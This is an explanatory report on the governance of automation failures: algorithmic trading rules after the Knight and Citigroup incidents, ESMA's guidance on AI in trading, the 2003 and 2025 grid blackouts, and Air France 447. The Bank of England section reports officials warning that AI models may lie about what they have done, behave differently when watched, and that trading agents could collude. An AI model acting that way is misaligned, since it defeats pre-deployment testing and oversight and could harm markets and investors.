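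Trading firms and exchanges objected strongly. The CFTC cut the three levels of checks to two in 2016, and in June 2020 it voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal. In statements included in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the commissioners disagreed about the decision. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that Regulation AT was based on the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have kept a 2015 list of controls in force while the technology changed. Brian Quintenz called the source-code provision "likely unconstitutional" and thought that firms' self-interest already led them to address many of the risks.

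Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, replied that Knight had shown the flash crash was not a one-off. He also pointed to the autumn of 2019, when the volume of data in one futures market reportedly rose tenfold and the exchange tightened its limits only afterwards. The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with a proposal for three short principles, which it adopted in December 2020. They require exchanges to prevent, detect and report disruptions from electronic trading of any kind, and they drop the special treatment of automated traders that Regulation AT had proposed.

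Knight's accident weakens the argument that self-interest will make firms protect themselves, since few firms have had a better reason to avoid an accident. But access to source code would probably not have helped either, because the new program worked but was missing from one server. Inspectors could have used the code to investigate a crash, which researchers studying the 2010 crash could not do, but inspectors can also get code by subpoena. Losing the requirement for checks at the trading firms themselves probably mattered more.

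### Europe's rules and an order for $444 billion

The European Union set detailed rules for trading algorithms in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and a technical standard called RTS 6. Both have applied since January 2018. Firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Their systems must cope with twice the peak traffic of the previous six months. They must limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat a trade without a person stepping in. They also need a kill function, which cancels all the firm's waiting orders at once, and staff who monitor trading as it happens. Several of these measures could have stopped Knight's router within minutes.

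The rules for trading algorithms did not prevent the flash crash of 2 May 2022, which hit the Nordic exchanges hardest. It began at the London arm of Citigroup, where British rules derived from MiFID II applied. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

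| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The sale that the trader intended | $58 million |
| The order that the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| Stopped on arrival in the trading system | about $7 billion |
| Passed to an algorithm to sell over the rest of the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during the selling | $163 billion |
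| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped nearly all of the order, partly because the algorithm sold in small slices. The third of a percent that got through was still a large amount to sell in a few minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

At 8:56 a.m. the trader had received a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the mistake. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although a desk in New York had had one since 2013.

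The monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Another team raised the alarm by e-mail at 9:31, but the trader had already spotted the error and cancelled the order at 9:10. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them. Testing systems separately can miss faults in how they work together.

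The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million. This was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised on the case. As in the United States, the first case came only after an accident.

### A broad definition that never mentions AI

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, responded by reviewing the checks that firms make before sending orders (ESMA, 2024). Most firms had such checks, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA published guidance on 26 February 2026 in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but it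 sets out what national regulators should look for.

ESMA reads the legal definition of algorithmic trading very broadly. If a computer decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, the trade counts as algorithmic trading, even if a person approves every order before it goes out. The main exceptions are software that only chooses the exchange and software that processes completed trades. Knight's router would count because it split orders, and so would Waddell & Reed's 9% program. ESMA remarks that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

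The guidance also covers the kind of loop that ruined Knight. ESMA expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, because checking each child order separately isn't enough. A limit that the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones.

This definition is so broad that regulators rarely have to decide whether a program is intelligent. A firm that uses machine learning has the same duties as one that uses a fixed formula. But those duties were written with ordinary programs in mind, and ESMA points out that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. The EU AI Act adds little, since its list of high-risk uses leaves out algorithmic trading.

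ESMA therefore explains how the existing duties apply to AI. Firms should include their use of AI in their annual assessment. They should consider retesting a system after retraining it, and watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change. Their order limits should take into account AI that only produces trading signals, even if an older kind of program places the orders. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains responsible for it.

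The most demanding point is explainability. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This is hard to do for a large neural network, though easy for a 9% rule. If national regulators took the requirement seriously, a standard that never mentions AI could restrict its use quite severely.

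An AI system that only suggests trades for a person to place by hand falls outside the definition. ESMA still expects firms that use such a system to guard against mistaken orders. But if thousands of people followed the same suggestion, prices could move much as they would if the software had traded by itself.

### Machine learning and correlated trading

ESMA reports that some firms already use deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals. But according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment, partly because they found it too hard to interpret and predict. Both accounts can be right if most of the use is still experimental or outside these core activities. The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly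 quickly, as the technology improved.

Its main concern about markets is that AI systems might all do the same thing at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described in April 2025 how AI-based strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and then react alike under stress. Even a little similarity matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that N traders each buy or sell a random amount, typically s contracts, and that r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The typical gap between all their buying and all their selling is

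gap = s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

If 100 traders each trade 100 contracts, the gap is 1,000 contracts when they act independently, about 3,300 at a correlation of 0.1, about 7,100 at 0.5, and 10,000 when they all act as one. In the 2010 crash, the intermediaries together held at most 6,000 contracts. Real traders react to prices and to each other, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a market could become fragile without any trader getting bigger.

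No firm's own checks would catch this, because every order could be within the firm's limits. The committee also said that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the cost of sharper price movements to everyone else.

So far the argument rests more on reasoning than on observation. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) describes simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and whether giving them different objectives could prevent it. The Bank is working on this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* from the Hong Kong outlet now財經.

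Herding doesn't require AI. In 2010, programs that different firms had written separately stopped buying at the same time. In early 2026, when war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds unwound similar bets on British government bonds. Hedge funds' net borrowing against those bonds fell by 21%, but the market coped. Nobody has established whether AI agents would be more alike than these traders were, though they might be if many firms built them on the same few models.

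In a June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If this comparison is accurate, it is a problem for RTS 6, because testing software before use is much less useful if the software behaves differently afterwards.

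By November the warnings were more specific. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, said that trading agents could collude and could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

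The Bank is studying a kill switch for the whole market, which would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. A kill switch is plainly useful for a single firm like Knight, because the market can do without one broken router. It is less clear what would happen if regulators switched off many agents at once and left the market open. Some of those agents might be market makers, and in 2010 the largest falls in individual share prices came after firms' systems had shut themselves down.

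## The 2003 and 2025 blackouts and the automation of the power grid

Nearly every large line and generator on a power grid has an automatic switch that disconnects it when a measurement goes outside set limits, usually before an operator could react. On 14 August 2003 in North America, and on 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, many of these switches opened within minutes, mostly as their owners had set them to, and tens of millions of people lost power.

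### How operators keep a grid in balance

A grid stores very little energy, so generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its standard value, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Excess supply raises the frequency. Large deviations can damage turbines, so if the frequency falls far enough, automatic devices cut off blocks of customers as a last resort, which is called load shedding.

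Individual generators respond to a deviation first. Each territory's central balancing program, called automatic generation control, then corrects what remains. It uses the area control error (ACE), which is the gap between actual and scheduled outflow, minus the help expected from the territory at the current frequency. In NERC's example, ACE stayed at zero for a neighbour that was helping after a power station failed elsewhere. Suppose the territory with the failed station loses 600 megawatts of generation, frequency falls by a tenth of a hertz, and the expected help is again 50 megawatts for a drop of that size. The territory's other generators automatically add 50 megawatts, so its outflow falls to 550 megawatts below schedule. ACE is then −550 − 50 = −600, and the program orders 600 megawatts more to replace the full loss.

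Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage with reactive power, the energy that sustains electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it has the opposite effect. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so each region needs its own sources. Power lines supply reactive power when they carry little electricity and absorb it when they carry a lot.

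Operators also have to keep the grid able to survive the sudden loss of its most important line or generator, a requirement engineers call the N−1 criterion. In 2003, NERC's policy gave operators 30 minutes after such a loss to get ready for the next one. To do this, they need an accurate picture of the grid, which meters alone can't provide because some equipment has none and some readings are wrong.

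A state estimator is a program that fills the gaps. It combines the readings with a model of the network and looks for the flows and voltages that obey the laws of physics and come closest to the readings, typically by minimising

sum of ((reading − estimate) / typical meter error)²

Suppose meters show 100 megawatts flowing into a junction, and 60 and 43 flowing out. These readings can't all be right. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is 101 in, and 59 and 42 out. But if the program's model of the grid includes a line that is out of service, there may be no estimate that fits the readings well. Another program uses the estimate to simulate what would happen if each important line or generator failed. Alarm software alerts operators when a switch opens or a measurement crosses a limit, since nobody could watch thousands of readings.

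### Relays that act without operators

A relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and opens the switches around it if it detects a fault, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. The most common type on long-distance lines calculates the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit makes the current (I) surge and the voltage (V) drop, so the impedance, Z = V/I, becomes small. But a heavy overload also lowers Z. If the current is 50% above normal and the voltage 10% below, Z is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60% of its usual value. A relay might measure the same value for a distant short circuit.

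Each relay checks three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches far beyond the line, in case a relay elsewhere fails, and acts after one or two seconds. Because Zone 3 must detect distant faults, it responds to a higher impedance (Z) than the other two, so an overload can set it off more easily.

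### FirstEnergy loses its alarms

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the North American blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw a much wider region and was supposed to notice problems that a single utility might miss.

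MISO lost its state estimator first. At about 12:15 p.m. the program produced a poor fit because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and corrected the problem by 1 p.m., but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 2:40. By then a second line had failed and the model didn't reflect it, so the estimator still didn't work. The second line had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland and mattered only because MISO's software had the wrong information about it. MISO did not have its tools fully back until 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

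FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 2:14 p.m. The alarm program stalled while processing an event, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. At 2:41 the server running the program failed. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. The backup could protect against broken hardware, but not against a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

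GE Energy, which supplied the software, took about eight weeks to find the bug. Its engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce it, according to The Register (2004). They identified a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. Both processes had gained permission to write to the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and disabled the alarms. This could happen only in a window of milliseconds.

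FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarm system had failed, because nothing alerted them to the failure and the lack of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly disconnected, an operator replied that there was no sign of it. Chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. The servers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the first one at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but did not check with the control room whether the alarms worked. The operators did not tell the IT staff that nothing was updating until 3:42, when one said, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

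Bainbridge had pointed out that people are bad at monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. FirstEnergy's operators had a harder task, because they had learned to assume that nothing was wrong when no alarms sounded.

The server failures also twice interrupted FirstEnergy's automatic generation control, the software that adjusted its generators, for less than half an hour in all. The task force found no apparent harm from this. The company could manage for a while without this software, but not without the software that only passed information to people.

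### Trees and the relay cascade

While its alarms were silent, FirstEnergy was losing the main lines that carried power towards Cleveland.

| Time | Line | Load, as share of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 3:32:03 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 3:41:35 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 4:05:57 p.m. | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | Relay, with no fault on the line |

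The first three lines to fail were all within their ratings when they sagged into trees, as lines do when they heat up and expand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the trees had grown too tall. A tree-trimming crew working nearby saw the second contact. The neglected trees were another common-cause failure, which undermined the N−1 plan's assumption that two important lines are unlikely to fail in the same half hour.

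Each time a line disconnected, its power moved to the others. After the first loss, FirstEnergy no longer met the N−1 criterion and had 30 minutes to correct this. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first. Even a fully informed operator who kept to the deadline might have lost the second line, but would then have known how serious the situation was.

At 3:39 the smaller lines also began to fail, and several of these did sag because they were overloaded. FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of its total load. It had no automatic system for this, and its operators did not understand the situation well enough to do it by hand.

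Just before the Sammis–Star line disconnected, it was carrying about 120% of its rated current at 91% of normal voltage. If we ignore the phase difference between current and voltage, which relays also measure, the apparent impedance (voltage divided by current) was roughly 0.91 / 1.2, or 76% of its value at full load. The line's zone 3 relay could not distinguish this from a distant short circuit, and opened the line.

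Over the next five minutes, 13 more important lines disconnected because of zone 3 relays or others with similar settings. With its usual routes gone, power surged the other way around Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario towards Detroit and Cleveland, and set off more relays. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days.

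GE Energy (2004) objected to claims that its software had caused the blackout, and said that operators had access to accurate information. This is partly right. The bug didn't start the blackout or cause power lines to touch trees, and FirstEnergy's system went on collecting good data and sending it to its neighbours. FirstEnergy also did not routinely simulate the loss of its lines, with or without alarms. But its operators believed the alarms were working, so they had no reason to search screen after screen for trouble. The bug therefore took away more than an hour in which people might have stopped the blackout.

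### From voluntary standards to law

The grid had rules in 2003, but nobody could enforce them. The industry had set up NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and NERC relied on what the task force called "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest of all those involved". NERC identified seven violations of its policies on 14 August by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM, MISO's counterpart to the east, but had no power to fine them.

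NERC also had no standard for keeping trees away from lines and no detailed requirements for testing control-room software. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the company was not running the latest version. ADTmag's *Don't shoot the developer* (2004) quotes instructions issued after the blackout for FirstEnergy to install every fix needed for reliable operation until it replaced the system.

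The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, chose NERC to write and enforce the standards, subject to its approval. The first ones became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Later standards deal with the failures of 2003 quite directly:

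| Failure in 2003 | What a mandatory standard now requires |
|---|---|
| The alarm program stalled unnoticed | A monitor that notifies operators if the alarm program fails |
| Nobody was assessing the grid's ability to survive another loss | An assessment at least every 30 minutes |
| Relays disconnected overloaded lines that had no fault | Settings that, in the usual case, tolerate 150% of a line's rating at 85% of normal voltage |
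| Trees grew into the lines | Minimum clearances between trees and major lines |

The relay standard would probably have kept the Sammis–Star line in service for longer. It requires that relays not disconnect a line carrying up to 150% of its rated current at 85% of normal voltage. At that limit, the impedance the relay measures (voltage divided by current) is 57% of its full-load value, whereas Sammis–Star disconnected at 76%.

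For control-room software, the standards mostly prescribe a result and let the operator choose the method. For example, they don't require a state estimator, as long as somebody makes the assessment every 30 minutes. A utility that used machine learning for the assessment would have the same duty. Separate cybersecurity standards require utilities to check regularly for security patches, but the bug in the alarm program wasn't a security flaw.

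The requirement for an alarm monitor took effect only in 2018, 15 years after FirstEnergy showed the need for one. Mandatory standards haven't ended large blackouts. In September 2011 about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power, and investigators again found that operators had known too little about conditions on neighbouring systems. Such events are too rare for anyone to measure how many the standards have prevented.

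### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The voltage in Spain was too high, the opposite of the problem in Ohio. A panel of European experts concluded that the blackout was the first of its kind, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

It was a typical spring morning, with plenty of solar power, falling prices and exports of up to 5,000 megawatts. Voltage began to vary more at about 9 a.m., according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Shortly after noon, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings partly by reducing exports and connecting more lines. Both steps also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power.

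The first generators disconnected at 12:32 p.m., and the grid collapsed within about 90 seconds. By then, wind, solar and solar-thermal plants with a combined output of more than 2,500 megawatts had suddenly disconnected, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network had passed 435 kilovolts, according to Power Peak Digest's report on the panel's earlier factual findings. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the entire demand of both countries, according to Digital Substation. Portugal restored its transmission system shortly after midnight, and Spain did so at 4 a.m.

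A generator can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If high voltage makes it disconnect to protect itself, the voltage rises further. Suppose, using invented figures, that three plants have limits of 435, 437 and 440 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. At 434, no plant disconnects. At 435, the first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to 438, which disconnects the second and raises it to 441, which disconnects the third. If the limits were 435, 439 and 443 instead, only the first plant would disconnect. Each owner could defend its limit in either case, but none could tell from that limit alone whether the plants together were safe.

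Many small solar installations also disconnected. They are sensitive to high voltage even when the main network is within its limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Once the loss of generation had lowered the frequency, automatic load shedding cut off customers. This was the right response to low frequency, but it reduced the load on the lines, which tended to raise the voltage further.

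Spain's rules left a gap in voltage control. Large conventional power stations had to adjust their reactive power continuously to hold a target voltage, but wind and solar farms had to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and real power regardless of the voltage. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided each day which conventional stations it needed for voltage control, and its staff switched the network's own voltage-lowering equipment by hand.

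The fixed ratio could make high voltage worse. Spanish farms normally kept to a power factor of about 0.98, at which a solar farm producing 1,000 megawatts can absorb about 200 megavars of reactive power. If the farm halves its output, it absorbs only 100, even if the voltage is already too high. This would comply with the rule, although modern solar equipment could have controlled the voltage better if the rule had allowed it. In June 2025 the regulator approved a change to let wind and solar farms take part in active voltage control.

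### The panel's findings and the dispute over blame

TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that EU rules require an investigation of an incident this severe. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report on 20 March. The 49-member panel found many interacting causes: power swings, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, sudden cuts in output, disconnected generators and uneven means of stabilising the system. It said existing technology was enough to carry out its recommendations.

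The panel assigned no blame. This may have made companies more willing to cooperate, but it also suited some of those involved. Red Eléctrica had a seat on the panel, although experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired it. The investigators of the 2003 North American blackout were blunter and listed the failures of FirstEnergy and MISO by name.

People in Spain have been arguing about who was responsible ever since. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the panel reported, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Marina Serrano, who heads the association of large electricity companies, accuses Red Eléctrica of running the system that day with the least synchronous generation of the year (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)) and of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage.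 Synchronous generation comes from conventional power stations whose turbines turn in step with the grid. The association's members own many of those stations, so they have an obvious interest in blaming Red Eléctrica.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that politicians and experts also disagree about whether Spain relies too heavily on renewable energy. The panel's findings don't support a simple claim that it does. Solar and wind plants did disconnect, and they did little to control voltage, but the rules had not required them to do more.

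Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, has criticised how Red Eléctrica coordinated the recovery and wants it to more closely supervise the power stations that restart the grid (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). It has also opened about fifty penalty cases. In October it expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, 2026, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*).

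By early December 2026 the CNMC had worked out its first proposed fines, which are for minor breaches and have a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). It classed only three cases as very serious, against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the utility Iberdrola and the company ANAT (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). An open case doesn't establish fault, so legal responsibility remained unsettled more than 19 months after the blackout.

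### Protecting each device and protecting the grid

Relays are still worth having. A large generator is expensive and slow to replace, and one that a relay disconnects before it is damaged can help restart the grid a few hours later. Relays also helped to stop the 2003 blackout from spreading, by separating New York from the parts of Pennsylvania that stayed on. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they had not caused it. It thought that without them the overloaded lines might have held for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for somebody to act.

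A more convincing explanation is that each owner chose settings mainly to protect its own equipment. An owner pays the full cost of a wrecked turbine but only a small part of the cost of a blackout, so it has good reason to disconnect early. In 2003 some generators disconnected when voltage fell to 90% of normal, although the task force saw no reason for a setting above 80%. Others disconnected before load shedding could restore the balance. Trading firms' limits worked similarly in the flash crash, when each firm stopped buying to protect itself.

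One remedy is for a regulator to coordinate the settings, as the North American relay standard now does. Another is to let less of a disturbance through, as Dulac and colleagues would recommend. Québec almost entirely escaped the 2003 blackout because its main links to the neighbouring grid use direct current, which disturbances cross less easily. However, such links can't deliver instant help when a power station fails.

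More automation might also have prevented the 2003 blackout, if it had shed load in Cleveland and Akron when voltage fell. But the same system would not have helped in Spain in 2025, where the voltage was too high. Engineers have to decide in advance which emergency an automatic defence is for, and they tend to choose one they have seen before.

The task force on the 2003 blackout found that the transmission relays had operated as their owners had set them. The danger came from how those settings combined. Finding it required studying the whole grid, which was extremely difficult even with hindsight. Nearly eight months after the blackout, the investigators' simulation had reached only 4:10:40 p.m., less than five minutes into the cascade. For about 40% of the generators that had shut down, they had no useful information about the cause.

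## Flight control software, Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that embedded automation went ungoverned. A regulator must approve an airliner's design, including its software, before it can carry passengers. After a crash, independent investigators usually publish a detailed account of what went wrong.

The safety record is very good. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Software rules don't explain all of this improvement, because engines, navigation, weather radar and pilot training improved too. But the risk fell about 39-fold while computers took over much of the flying, even though the later period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a small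 piece of flight software contributed to 346 deaths.

The 737 MAX and the Airbus A330 that crashed as Air France flight 447 in 2009 had both gone through this approval process. In both cases, approval depended on an assumption about what pilots would do in the first few seconds after a failure.

### Hazard categories and software levels

Aircraft manufacturers have to work out what would happen if each function failed, and sort the failures by severity. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved. The main software standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011 to replace DO-178B.

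| Category | Typical effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Some deaths or serious injuries, or an overwhelmed crew | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
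| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

Testing alone cannot show that software meets the limit for catastrophic failures. Running a program for T hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, the program would have to run without failing for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. DO-178C therefore concentrates on how people write and check the program.

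At level A, all code must trace back to a requirement, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a function should push the nose down only if a sensor shows the nose too high, the wing flaps are up and the autopilot is off. These conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the function acts. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the function does nothing. These tests would expose a missing flap check but not a design that relies on a broken sensor, because DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements, and a separate safety assessment has to establish whether the requirements are safe.

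That assessment depends heavily on the crew. The same fault may be classified as major if pilots can easily correct it and as catastrophic if they can't. Overestimating how well pilots will respond therefore leads to less demanding requirements for the equipment.

Regulators also let manufacturers do much of the checking. US law allows the FAA to authorise a company's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, and most other aviation authorities do something similar. JATR, an international team that the FAA convened after the MAX crashes, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's organisation for these approvals had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners.

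### Air France 447 loses its airspeed

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Early the next morning, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested.

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a certain point, beyond which it falls and the aircraft stalls. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

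The A330's computers normally prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Airbus calls these rules normal law. They rely on airspeed readings from three separate systems, which use Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, explains that the computers use the middle reading of the three, but if one strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, or if the resulting speed drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall.

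Comparing the three probes is a good defence against one faulty probe. But on flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked all three at about the same time, and comparing them could not correct this common-cause failure.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right seat takes control and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
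| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops within seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
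| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault made the left display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one wrong for at most 61, in a sequence that lasted four minutes and 23 seconds. In alternate law an A330 still tends to hold its flight path, and BEA thought the pilots needed to make only moderate corrections, mainly to keep the wings level. Instead, the aircraft climbed, at one point at 7,000 feet a minute, and lost speed. Within a minute it was outside the range in which it could fly safely.

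### Why the handover failed

The crew of Air France 447 had to take over when the automation could no longer cope, the point at which Bainbridge had expected people to be least prepared. The computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds but did not display a message about them. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some protections, and the messages changed quickly. Neither copilot asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist.

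Other information in the cockpit was misleading. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back without anyone selecting it, and just before the stall warning it was directing the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The copilot may also have mistaken the shaking caused by a stalling wing for a sign of flying too fast. At one point he tried to extend the speedbrakes.

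The stall warning's logic made this much worse. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turn the warning off, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and false alarms are also dangerous. The designers evidently did not anticipate an aircraft falling with its nose up at an angle of attack of 40 degrees. In that position, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Correctly lowering the nose restored the readings and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

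In training, neither pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in simulators at about 10,000 feet, knowing that a stall was coming. In cruise, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning. The stick gave them little sign of an approaching stall, because in alternate law the A330 can slow down until it stalls without anyone pulling back. On older designs, the pilot has to pull back more and more as the aircraft slows, and so can feel the stall developing.

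The captain might have seen the problem afresh, but he had missed the first 90 seconds of the emergency, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control of the plane and had tried everything.

In March 2009, after reviewing earlier icing incidents, the European regulator EASA wrote that it still classed them as "major" and would not make airlines replace the probes. Air France had decided to replace them anyway, and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. EASA's rating assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. BEA found that this assumption did not hold in the accident. Calm diagnosis depends on steadying the aircraft first, so if the crew can't do that, both defences fail together.

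The two pilots' control inputs caused the stall, but BEA thought other pilots might react in the same way. It had studied similar incidents in which other crews also took brief stall warnings for false alarms.

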